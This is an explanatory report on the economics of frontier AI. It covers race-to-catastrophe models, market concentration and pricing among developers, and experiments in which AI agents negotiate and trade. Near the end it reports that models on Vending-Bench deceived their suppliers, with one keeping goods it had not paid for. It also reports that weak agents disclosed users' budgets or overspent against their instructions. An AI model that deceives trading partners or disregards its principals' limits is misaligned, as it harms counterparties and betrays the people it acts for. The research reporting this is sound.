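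Slow monitoring makes the race more dangerous. If a firm learns only after a long delay that its rival has stopped, the firm that stops first falls behind while the danger continues. Beyond a certain average delay, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. With fast monitoring, both firms stop, but each would prefer the other to stop first, so they may overshoot the ceiling by an amount that shrinks as monitoring speeds up.

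How much delay the firms can tolerate depends on the danger. In another illustration, the risk of disaster is constant at 1 per unit of time. If the unit is a year, the chance of disaster in the first year of racing is 63%. Racing forever is then an equilibrium only if news that a firm has stopped takes more than 15 years to arrive on average.

When each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops racing, the outcome depends on how much the firms trust each other. With very little trust, every equilibrium is a race to disaster, even if both firms are rational. With more trust, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria. With high trust, rational firms usually stop.

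Faster monitoring can hurt when trust is low. In the same illustration, suppose each firm gives its rival only an 8% chance of being rational. If news of whether the rival has stopped takes three years on average, rational firms can still agree to stop at the same moment. If it takes one year, a firm loses so little by waiting for confirmation that neither will stop without it, and every equilibrium is a race to disaster. If it takes three months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, and the chance that two rational firms race forever falls to at most 60%. If each firm instead gives its rival a 50% chance of being rational, a one-year delay leaves two rational firms with a less than 2% chance of racing forever.

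Fudenberg and Koh derive their limits for a broad class of profit and risk formulas, but they do not estimate any of the numbers from data. Their results depend on the assumption that stopping ends the danger. If the danger continued at its current level after both firms stopped, only the added risk from further progress would restrain them. Firms that faced a severe but constant risk would then keep racing, since they would have little left to lose.

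### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much competition speeds up development. The model follows three laboratories from AI that can automate software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory devotes a fixed 5% of its computing power to safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making AI more capable and serving customers. Slower progress leaves more time for safety knowledge to build up. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the future profits of all three.

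The laboratories also compete for a commercial prize. Gan models this contest with the same kind of function as the example with γ, but uses arrival dates instead of technology levels. Each month of lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 1.08. If two rivals arrive at the same time and a third laboratory arrives a year before them, the third laboratory wins the prize 55% of the time.

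He compares racing with a common rule that sets one research share for every laboratory so as to maximize their joint profits. A racing laboratory will accept another month of delay only if it lowers cumulative risk by at least

N·r + κ·(N−1)·π

where N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is the sensitivity of the contest and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. Under a common rule, the threshold is only r.

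With Gan's values, a month of delay has to reduce cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points under the common rule to be worthwhile, and by 8.3 points in the race. Of the difference, 0.5 points arise because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger its research creates for the industry, which Gan calls the hazard externality. The other 7.5 points arise because a laboratory that arrives earlier takes the prize from another.

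| Case | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Time to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three laboratories, no reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
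| Four or five laboratories racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three laboratories, contest half as sensitive | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three laboratories, contest twice as sensitive | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that the common rule achieves. If the laboratories instead first take full account of the danger they create, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39% of the total improvement. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65%. When Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%, that average falls to 44%, so the contest is no longer the larger cause.

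Gan assumed the 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe, taking both from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing laboratories use half their computing power for capability research, and then chose κ to make that share an equilibrium. The 69 months follow from these and other assumptions, including that computing power keeps doubling every six months whatever the laboratories do. By month 69 they have almost 3,000 times as much computing power as at the start, which is why they can finish at all with 0.06% of it.

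Gan proves, without relying on these numbers, that laboratories move faster when racing than under a common rule whenever faster research increases the risk that a month's delay would avoid. This condition does not always hold. In his model, if nothing were learned about safety, a slower pace would only prolong exposure to danger, and laboratories would not slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule.

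Adding laboratories makes each one race harder because it has more rivals whose prizes it can take, and because it takes into account a smaller part of the total danger. The second effect depends on Gan's assumption that the same total danger is divided among more laboratories. If each newcomer instead adds its own danger, laboratories may spend a smaller share on research as their number grows, although the total risk still rises in the cases he calculated.

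Publishing every discovery immediately removes both reasons to race. All laboratories then advance together, so none can get ahead and each has the same chance of winning the prize. Every discovery also moves all of them closer to danger, so each laboratory takes the full risk into account. Gan proves that they choose the same pace as they would under a common rule. The result fails if laboratories publish late or keep some research private, and Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals who could use the discoveries.

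Restraint by one laboratory accomplishes much less than a common rule. If just one laboratory adopts the rule's research share, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. The restrained laboratory finishes about four years after the others, and its chance of winning the prize under Gan's contest function falls from one third to about 1%.

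On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord on safety controls and audits. The accord does not limit the speed of development, so in Gan's model it leaves the incentive to race unchanged. Even if the accord led all laboratories to raise their safety share from 5% to 25%, the laboratories would also increase capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 54%.

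### Capability that rivals cannot see

Neither model lets firms pause and start again. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which might represent progress in safety research, rises at a steady rate below the firms' top speed. Disaster can strike only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold.

The firms can race forever or pace themselves so that they stay at the threshold. When the danger from racing is low, the firms do not stay at the threshold in any equilibrium where their plans depend only on current technology levels. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and pacing are both equilibria. When the danger is high, pacing is an equilibrium but racing forever is not. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain.

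The two outcomes divide the market differently. If both firms race, the leader keeps its lead until a disaster occurs. If they follow the pacing plan from near the threshold, the leader holds back until the follower catches up, and the two then advance together. A leader far above the threshold prefers to keep racing, so pacing is possible only if safety research has not fallen too far behind.

Firms can also hide their progress by delaying release. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a new model earns profits, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only after a fixed lag. During the lag, a firm can secretly switch from pacing to racing. By the time the rival responds, the cheater has a lead the rival cannot close, because both now race at top speed.

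At intermediate levels of danger, firms can therefore sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough. The next table applies the formula to an invented case. The safety threshold rises at half the firms' top speed, and firms discount future profits by 10% a year. A year of progress at top speed multiplies a firm's own profits by 2.7 and divides its rival's by 2.6.

| Annual risk above the safety threshold | Longest lag at which both firms can hold back |
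|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | None |
| 5% | 7.5 months |
| 10% | 19 months |
| 25% | 51 months |
| 50% or more | Any |

If a rival took 7.5 months to notice cheating, the cheater would gain almost four months' worth of top-speed progress. Its profits would then be 1.8 times the rival's for as long as both survived. At a risk of 5%, this advantage just offsets the danger, so a longer lag would make cheating worthwhile.

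A short lag makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it, because racing remains an equilibrium at every lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators such as METR inside each company could reveal progress before release and so shorten the lag. In the 1983 patent race model, however, secrecy keeps a follower in the contest by giving it a chance to catch up unseen. If rivals could watch each other's research closely, restraint would be easier to sustain, but a follower that could not earn a profit alongside the leader might give up sooner.

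## Why few firms may supply AI, and why prices can still fall

Gan fixes the number of laboratories in the race at three, and Fudenberg and Koh fix it at two. In a real market, the number depends on how many developers can cover their costs from sales. If costs grow faster than sales, developers drop out or merge until the rest can earn a profit. AI need not become expensive when that happens, because the price of the best model depends heavily on how good the second-best one is.

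### What it costs to supply AI

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024; later published in *Economic Policy*) distinguishes the large cost of training a general model from the smaller cost of adapting it to a particular use and the low cost of running it. It cites estimates that the computing power for training Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023, and that spending on computing for frontier models had been roughly tripling each year.

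Because training is a fixed cost, the developer with the most customers has the lowest average cost, which economists call an economy of scale. Developers also benefit from economies of scope, because one model can edit text, plan holidays and check computer code. A company that sells only translation has to recover its whole training cost from translation.

Scarce inputs make it even harder for new firms to enter. Korinek and Vipra cite a 2024 estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-center graphics chips. Skilled researchers prefer employers with plenty of chips and talented colleagues, so a newcomer has to pay more to hire them. Training data is also getting harder to collect. By 2024, 79% of American news sites were blocking OpenAI's data-collection software, and a newcomer may have to pay for text that older developers gathered for free.

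When chips are scarce, running a model can become expensive too. Sacra's *Anthropic*, which draws on the company's stock-market filing, puts revenue at $17.0 billion and computing and infrastructure costs at $9.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026. About $5 billion went on short-term computing, which costs more than capacity booked in advance. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this spending turned a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter loss of $567 million.

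Developers can avoid such costs by booking capacity years ahead. By early November, Anthropic had signed purchase and lease commitments of about $895 billion, with $69.8 billion due in the twelve months after September. It owes this money whether or not customers come. Long contracts therefore turn a running cost into a fixed one, which increases the advantage larger firms have.

### How many developers can a market support?

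The French mathematician Augustin Cournot published the standard model of competition among a few sellers in 1838. Each firm decides how much to sell, and the price falls until customers buy all of it. Suppose n firms sell the same product at the same running cost, and demand follows a straight line. If the keenest customer would pay a for a job that costs c to run, then

price = c + (a − c)/(n + 1)

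profit of each firm = S/(n + 1)² − F

Here F is the fixed cost of taking part, and S measures the size of the market. (A monopolist would earn S/4 before paying its fixed cost.) New firms enter as long as they expect a profit, so entry stops when

n + 1 = √(S/F)

With S = 360 and F = 10, the square root of S/F is 6 and the market supports five sellers. A sixth would reduce each firm's earnings to 7.3, less than the fixed cost of 10. If F rises to 90, the market supports only one seller. If the most any customer would pay for a job is $20 and the job costs $2 to run, the price is $5 with five sellers and $11 with one.

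If S and F grow at the same rate, the number of sellers stays the same. In the next table, S starts at 360 and the fixed cost F starts at 10 and triples every year, which is roughly the past trend in training costs.

| Yearly growth of the market | Sellers at the start | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Triples | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Quadruples | 5 | 7 | 9 |

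Korinek and Vipra also weigh rising investment against a growing market, and they leave open which will grow faster. Anthropic's figures for 2026 suggest that sales have recently grown faster. In the first nine months of the year, its revenue was 13 times that of a year earlier, while its computing and infrastructure costs were 4.3 times as high. But one successful company's revenue can grow faster than the whole market, and these costs include running models as well as training them.

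Investors also keep more developers in business than current sales would support. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter from capefearadvisors, OpenAI reportedly had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 and costs of $34 billion. Such losses make sense only if investors expect S to grow much larger or some rivals to leave.

In Cournot's model, a higher training cost raises the price only by reducing the number of sellers. Lower running costs reduce the price even under monopoly. If a job costs $1 to run instead of $2, the monopolist's most profitable price falls from $11 to $10.50, and the price with five sellers falls from $5 to $4.17.

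### What the best model can charge

Cournot's firms sell identical products, whereas AI models differ in quality. Suppose a job done by the best model is worth $50 to a customer, the same job done by the second-best model is worth $40, and each costs $2 to run. The runner-up can cut its price to $2, which would leave the customer with a gain of $38. The leader has to offer at least as good a deal, so it can charge at most $12:

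leader's highest price = runner-up's running cost + difference in value

The leader's rent is $10 a job, which equals the quality gap. The customer's gain of $38 depends only on the runner-up. If the leader improves its model until a job is worth $80, it can charge $42 and the customer gains nothing extra. If instead the runner-up improves until its output is worth $48, the leader's highest price falls to $4. Two close rivals are therefore enough to keep prices low, provided they don't collude.

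A third model, worth $25 a job, has no effect on the price while the runner-up stays in the market. If the runner-up leaves, the leader can charge $27. The runner-up might well leave, because in this example it sells nothing and cannot recover its training cost. It has a reason to stay if it expects to lead later, or if some customers prefer its model for their kind of work.

To hold down the leader's price, the runner-up also needs enough chips to serve everyone. If it could handle only half the jobs, the leader could let it sell out and charge the remaining customers up to $50. If a general chip shortage instead raises both developers' running costs from $2 to $6, the leader's highest price rises to $16, but its rent stays at $10 because the extra $4 goes to whoever supplies the computing power.

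The leading models were close substitutes when Korinek and Vipra were writing in November 2024. On a leaderboard where people compared two answers without knowing which model wrote them, OpenAI's top-ranked model had only a 55% chance of beating Google's. Observers thought prices barely covered running costs, as happens in the example when the quality gap is small.

### Faster progress raises costs and shortens leads

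The leader keeps its rent only until a rival releases something better. Suppose customers order 100 million jobs a month. A rent of $10 a job brings in $1 billion a month, so a model that cost $3 billion to train has to stay ahead for three months to recover that cost. If it stays ahead for six, the developer makes a $3 billion profit.

Now suppose progress speeds up, so that the next model costs $6 billion and its lead lasts only three months. With the same quality gap and number of jobs, the developer loses $3 billion. To break even, it needs twice as many jobs or twice the quality gap. Otherwise, some developers will quit, and the survivors' leads will last longer because fewer rivals are trying to overtake them. Rapid progress can therefore reduce both the number of developers and each model's rents.

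Short leads also give newcomers more chances. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and 17 months later its Grok-2 model was among the top three. This required a great deal of money, but xAI did not have to match all the research its older rivals had funded.

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, measured how quickly AI models lose value. They used weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between models by changing one line of code. Between February 2024 and October 2026, a typical frontier model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and kept only about 4% of its original share after a year. If the market had not grown, such a model would have earned about as much over its whole life as it would in 17 weeks at its initial rate.

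The market grew about twelvefold over a typical model's first year, so a frontier model still on sale after a year brought in only about 8% less revenue than at first. But OpenRouter has grown faster than the largest developers. If the market had grown only as fast as those developers, the model's revenue would have fallen by 67% to 78%.

Rivals' new models took about four fifths of the lost share. A leading model typically faced a comparable release from another developer more than once every two weeks. Zhang and colleagues express the resulting decline as

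rate at which a model loses share ≈ θ × rivals' rate of improvement

where θ measures how strongly customers respond to quality. They estimate that θ is about 2.7, so a model that is one standard deviation more capable gets about 15 times the share of an otherwise identical one. If rivals improve by one standard deviation a year, the formula implies that a model with a small share of the market loses half of it in 13 weeks. If they improve twice as fast, it takes less than seven.

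A developer's know-how keeps its value much longer than any of its models. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a single model loses 96% of its value in a year, while the capability a developer carries into its next models loses 40% to 50%. A company can therefore stay near the top for years even though each of its models becomes obsolete in months.

They also argue that developers invest too little in better models. They calculate that the profit a better model takes from rivals is only about three quarters of the benefit that customers receive without paying for it. In patent-race models, by contrast, firms overspend. The calculation also leaves out the dangers that make racing harmful in Gan's model.

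### Could one developer take the whole market?

Digital platform markets often began with many entrants that lost money for years and ended with one or a few survivors earning monopoly profits, a process economists call tipping. Korinek and Vipra ask whether the forces that caused it also exist in AI. Economies of scale and scope clearly do. Network effects, which make a service more valuable as more people join, are much weaker, since a ChatGPT user gains little directly when someone else signs up.

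User data can help a leader, because more customers provide more material for training the next model. But user data is not the main source of quality improvements, and the economist Joshua Gans has shown that a follower can benefit more than the leader if each extra batch of data adds much less than the one before. Customers' habits also help a leader. To make switching easier, Korinek and Vipra suggest common technical standards and services that give access to several developers' models for one fee.

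AI companies can use AI to do AI research, a feedback loop that platforms lacked and that could widen a leader's lead. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic presents having AI improve AI as its core plan and warns investors that it will otherwise lose to its rivals.

A dominant company in a neighboring market could also extend its power into AI through vertical integration, in which one company owns successive stages of production. Integration sometimes lowers prices. In the earlier monopoly example, suppose a monopoly chip owner sells computing power to a monopoly developer. The chip owner spends $2 to supply the computing for a job and charges the developer $11. The developer adds its own markup and charges customers $15.50. A single company that owned both would charge customers $11 and earn more than the two separate companies combined.

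The danger is that an integrated company may refuse to supply its rivals. If the leader's parent company controlled the chips the runner-up needs and stopped supplying them, the leader could raise its price from $12 to $27, the most it could charge with the third-best model as its closest competitor. Exclusive contracts can have a similar effect without a merger. Korinek and Vipra warned in 2024 that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, could use that position against OpenAI while building competing models.

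Anthropic depends on a rival, Google, which invests in the company, competes with it and has a contract to supply it with at least $121.3 billion of computing. Google profits from Anthropic's success as an investor and supplier, so it has a reason not to cut Anthropic off, but it could still get better terms for itself from a company with few alternatives.

An AI supplier that starts competing with its customers can lose them to a rival supplier. After Anthropic released a product for lawyers, the contract-review company Spellbook moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites. Spellbook could switch because OpenAI was selling a good substitute.

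### Prices and market shares in 2026

Zhang and colleagues compare models of similar capability, speed and other features, and find that prices fell by 71% a year between 2024 and 2026. The average price that customers paid fell by only 17% a year, partly because they moved to more capable models.

Developers rarely cut the prices of existing models. Across models that stayed on sale, prices fell by an average of 14% a year, but rose by about 11% when weighted by use. In the $50 example, a leader that falls behind has to cut its price to keep any customers, whereas on OpenRouter an overtaken model's price usually stays the same and its customers gradually leave. The developer still loses its income to competition, but through lost sales instead of lower prices.

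Some developers have cut prices too. Anthropic estimated that price reductions lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, or 3.5% of third-quarter revenue.

Models that cost more to train do not have proportionally higher prices. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that a tenfold increase in training cost goes with a price about 2.7 times as high, which suggests that developers spread the cost over more customers. It also calculates that the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for AI services fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, equivalent to a change from 2.2 equal-sized sellers to 4.8. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, while DeepSeek's rose from nothing to 13%.

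The paper classifies the 2026 market as moderately concentrated, but it uses an older threshold of 2,500 points for high concentration. Under the current American threshold of 1,800, the market is still highly concentrated. The four largest companies have 81% of the market. On OpenRouter, ten models account for 88% of revenue in a typical week.

The leading firm's extra profit depends on how much quality customers need. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that AI models process) on OpenRouter, finds that closed models tend to be used for valuable tasks and open models for cheap, high-volume work. In *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026), the profit margin of the cheapest supplier that can do a job well enough varies considerably with the task and the required quality. When many models can meet that quality, even the best of them earns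 little extra profit.

The speed of turnover varies in the same way. Zhang and colleagues find that a frontier model's share of programming work halves in about nine weeks, while its share of role-play takes seven months to halve and its share of translation doesn't shrink. Better models matter less once existing ones are good enough. If that happened in programming, leads there would last longer but be worth less, because many cheap models could do the job.

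Customers' sensitivity to price is harder to measure. *State of AI* reports that a 10% lower price is associated with only about 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Zhang and colleagues account for quality and find that the same price difference is associated with about 7% more use. Even this figure is probably too low, because a seller facing such a weak response could earn more by charging more. Expensive models may have advantages that the data do not record, which would make customers seem less sensitive to price than they are.

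Many companies use more than one AI supplier. Sacra describes customers that use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new releases change which model is best for a task. In early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more than 80% of paid revenue on OpenRouter. It lost three quarters of that share within four weeks after Anthropic released its next model, and competitors also released models in those weeks.

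Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% from the first to the second quarter of 2026, but by only 47% from the second to the third. Mowshowitz thinks growth slowed partly because Anthropic's models had become less competitive with OpenAI's. In November, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second.

OpenRouter's data probably overstate how easily customers switch between models. The service attracts software developers who want a choice of models, and its data exclude products such as ChatGPT and large companies with negotiated contracts. An AI developer whose share of OpenRouter falls by half may keep most of its revenue for much longer if other customers have built their systems around its models.

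### A more crowded frontier

Developers could end up close in quality while their models remain good at different things. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, model this with developers that divide their investment among skills such as mathematics, programming and writing. Each developer wants to win as many comparisons with its rivals as possible, at the lowest cost:

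payoff = average chance of beating a rival − cost of investment

A developer's chance of winning in each skill depends on the difference between its skill level and its rival's, as in the contest functions of the previous section. If all developers turn investment into skills in the same way, there is an equilibrium in which they all build models with the same strengths. Developers with different advantages may specialize.

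In one of the paper's examples, two developers compete in two equally important skills, and each is four times as efficient as its rival at improving one of them. Each invests only in the skill it is better at improving. It wins two thirds of the comparisons in that skill and one third in the other, so both win half overall. A customer who needs only one of the skills would still clearly prefer one developer, which could charge more for its advantage.

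Whether followers catch up depends on diminishing returns. Suppose a developer's skill is the logarithm of 1 plus its total investment, and the leader has invested 99 against the follower's 9. The leader then wins 91% of comparisons. If both invest another 90, the leader wins only 66%, because the same investment improves the follower's skill much more. But if the leader keeps investing about ten times as much as the follower, it still wins about 91%. Raman and colleagues prove that the gaps disappear if returns diminish and followers keep closing part of each remaining gap.

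They then looked at 422 models from 59 organizations on LM Arena, a leaderboard based on people's choices between pairs of answers, using data from March 2024 to September 2026. When a developer replaced its best model, the new model improved more in the skills where the old one had been further behind. For every extra 10 points by which the old model trailed the best rival, the new one gained about 5 extra points. Developers still differed, though, and Cohere's models, for instance, stayed relatively strong in creative writing.

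Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53%, the gap to the 20th by 61%, and the gap to the 50th by 66%. One developer with many similar models could have caused part of this, but the number of developers within 100 points of the leader also rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. A model that trails by 100 points still wins about 36% of comparisons.

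Usage also became less concentrated among developers. Raman and colleagues calculate from the Herfindahl-Hirschman index that the effective number of developers on OpenRouter (the number of equal-sized sellers that would give the same index) rose to 2.7 times its January 2025 level by August 2026. They do not claim that leaderboards caused the convergence.

Their figures count tokens, not revenue. Suppose five developers each supply a fifth of all tokens, but one charges $10 per batch of tokens and the others charge $1. The effective number of developers is five by tokens but 1.9 by revenue, because the expensive developer collects 71% of the revenue. Since open models handle much of the cheap, high-volume work, revenue is probably more concentrated than use.

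The ratings may also hide differences that matter for difficult work. Someone comparing two short answers cannot easily tell which model would finish a long programming project. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which uses a set of tests instead of people's preferences, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 (*Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, 2026) and Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44 (*Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36...*, 2026). Meta is one of the largest owners of AI chips, so having a lot of computing power evidently does not guarantee a place at the frontier.

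A 21-point gap doesn't show how much Anthropic can charge, since the index doesn't measure what the difference is worth to customers. GPT-6.2 Astra also limits Anthropic's prices more than Muse Wonder does, because it is the closer substitute. For simpler work, much cheaper models may set the limit. Meta's Muse Ember scored 36, only 8 points below Muse Wonder, at about a fiftieth of the cost per task.

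## What happens when unequal AI agents trade with one another

Developers sell AI models to customers who may use them to trade. Liang and Xu (2026) report in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* that Walmart already uses AI agents to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind most such agents. When both sides of a deal use agents, the more capable agent may get better terms. The size of its advantage depends on each side's alternatives to the deal, how long each side can wait and what it can hide.

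### What decides the split

Suppose a seller would accept as little as $20 for a machine and a buyer would pay up to $50. Any price in between leaves both better off, and they have a $30 surplus to divide. Outside options narrow the range. If another shop sells the same machine for $28, even a very skilled negotiator cannot get more than $28 from a buyer who knows about the shop.

Patience matters when delay is costly. Suppose the two agents take turns to make offers, and a deal keeps only a fraction δ of its value for an agent after each further round. In a 1982 model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, the agent that makes the first offer gets

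share of agent 1 = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁·δ₂)

Agent 1 offers its partner δ₂ times what the partner would get by making the next offer, which is just enough that the partner gains nothing by waiting. If both values of δ are 0.9, Agent 1 gets 53% of the surplus. If its partner's δ falls to 0.4, Agent 1 gets 94%. The formula doesn't include skill, because both agents can calculate the same split and agree on it at once.

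Skill matters when one side has private information. Suppose a seller can make one final offer for a good that costs it $20, and knows only that the buyer is equally likely to be willing to pay $30 or $50. Asking for $30 earns $10 every time, while asking for $50 earns $30 half the time, or $15 on average. The seller therefore asks for $50, and half of the possible deals fail. A selling agent that identified the buyer's type correctly 80% of the time would earn $17 on average, and only 10% of the deals would fail. Buyers would gain $2 on average instead of nothing, because the agent would sometimes offer the $30 price to a buyer willing to pay $50. An agent that always identified the type correctly would earn $20 on average, and buyers would again gain nothing.

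### Sending a tougher delegate

Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that a person can bargain better through a delegate whose incentives differ from his own. As Hadfield and Koh explain, the best delegate is often less desperate for a deal than the person he represents. An owner can choose an AI agent's preferences quite freely, whereas a human delegate already has his own. The owners therefore play a game against each other when they choose their agents' preferences, before the agents meet.

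Suppose two owners have $30 to divide, and each can tell its agent either to be flexible or to be tough and reject anything below $20. Two flexible agents get $15 each. A tough agent gets $20 from a flexible one, which keeps $10, and two tough agents make no deal. If neither owner can see the other's instructions, there is an equilibrium in which each chooses toughness a third of the time. One deal in nine then fails, and each owner gets $13.33 on average, less than the $15 each would get if both agents were flexible. Hadfield and Koh warn that the freedom to choose agents' preferences could lead to a race to the bottom that destroys value in this way.

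Liang and Xu varied the agents' patience to test how it affects the split. They ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, in which a buyer with private information about demand agreed on a quantity and a payment with a seller. When the buyer was more patient, with a discount factor δ of 0.9 against the seller's 0.4, buyers got 71% of the surplus. With the values reversed, they got 40%. The theoretical shares are about 91% and 13%, so the models split the surplus more evenly than in theory.

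Owners did not clearly benefit from making their agents tougher than themselves. When the owner's real δ was 0.9, sellers did best on average by giving their agent the same value, and buyers using five of the nine models did better with a less patient agent. However, 0.9 was the highest value tested, so these owners could not have given their agents a higher one. Liang and Xu also varied only one side's instructions at a time, so they did not test what happens when both owners try to make their agent the tougher one.

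Ability had a smaller effect than patience on how agents split the surplus. A GPT-5.2 buyer got 52% of the surplus from a seller using the weaker GPT-5-mini, while a GPT-5-mini buyer got 35% from a GPT-5.2 seller. Ability was a poor predictor of these shares when the models came from different developers. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to the OpenAI and Google flagships. The weakest models also accepted loss-making contracts in 19% of negotiations, which the flagships almost never did.

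### Project Deal

Those negotiations involved invented goods, but in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees offered their own belongings. Claude interviewed each of them about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Each then got an agent with $100 to spend and instructions based on the interview. For a week, the agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals in a Slack channel without consulting anyone.

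Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. One all-Opus market was real, meaning that people exchanged goods according to its results. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants didn't know until the end which market was real or how the markets differed.

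| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

An item would cost about $5 more if Opus sold it to Haiku than if Haiku sold it to Opus, which is a substantial difference given that the median price was $12 and the average was $20. A broken folding bike, with the same buyer and seller each time, went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. If both sides upgrade from Haiku to Opus, however, the two price effects nearly cancel, because the price benefit comes from having a better agent than one's trading partner.

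Users of the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage. Participants rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference either, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) found that style did matter in a much larger competition, with 182,812 negotiations according to Liang and Xu. Warm agents did better overall, and dominant agents claimed more of the value in the deals they made.

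Project Deal was a pilot among colleagues who had volunteered and were spending gift money, so few had much reason to exploit each other. The price estimates cover only completed deals, and Opus may have been better at finding good opportunities as well as at haggling. The experiment also measured prices but not what each item was worth to its buyer. Opus and Haiku agents competed for the same goods, so some of the two extra deals per Opus user may have been deals that Haiku users would otherwise have made.

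### Weak sellers, fast answers and a shared street

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that sellers lose more than buyers do when their agent is weak. They had AI agents haggle over electronics, vehicles and houses. Compared with deals between two copies of the strong model DeepSeek-R1, weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more, while weaker sellers received 7% to 14% less. These figures are for the sale price, so the percentage loss in a seller's profit is larger. If a seller's costs are 70% of the normal price, a price 14% lower wipes out almost half of its profit.

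Some of these losses occurred because buyers' agents revealed how much the buyer could spend. Sellers' agents often asked, and many buyers' agents told them, despite instructions to avoid it. Some then paid more than the listed retail price. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, also exceeded its user's budget in about 12% of cases, compared with under 2% for DeepSeek-R1.

Speed can matter more than skill when AI agents trade. In *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulation by Microsoft researchers (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025), customers' agents search for restaurants and contractors, question the businesses' agents and place orders. The best models came close to the ideal result for customers, but only when the search worked perfectly. All models tended to take the first offer they received, which gave fast replies a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better quality. A business could exploit this by paying for faster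 computing, even if its agent was no better at bargaining.

The testing company Andon Labs has AI models run competing vending machines for a simulated year. In September 2026, according to its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol won three of four games and finished with an average of $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. When each model ran a machine without rivals, GPT-6 Sol made 56% more than Opus 5.5 and 37% more than Grok 4.7. Sharing a location reduced those leads to 30% and 33%, though four games are too few to be sure of this effect. All three models also deceived their suppliers. GPT-6 Sol, for example, kept goods it had not paid for, so part of an agent's success in this market may come from cheating.

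### How pricing agents avoid a price war

When the same sellers compete repeatedly, they may stop undercutting each other. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) uses a simulated market with two sellers whose products differ slightly and cost $1 to make. If each seller sets its most profitable price given the other's price, both charge $1.47 and each earns $22.30 per period. A monopolist that owned both would charge $1.93 and earn $33.75 per period from each.

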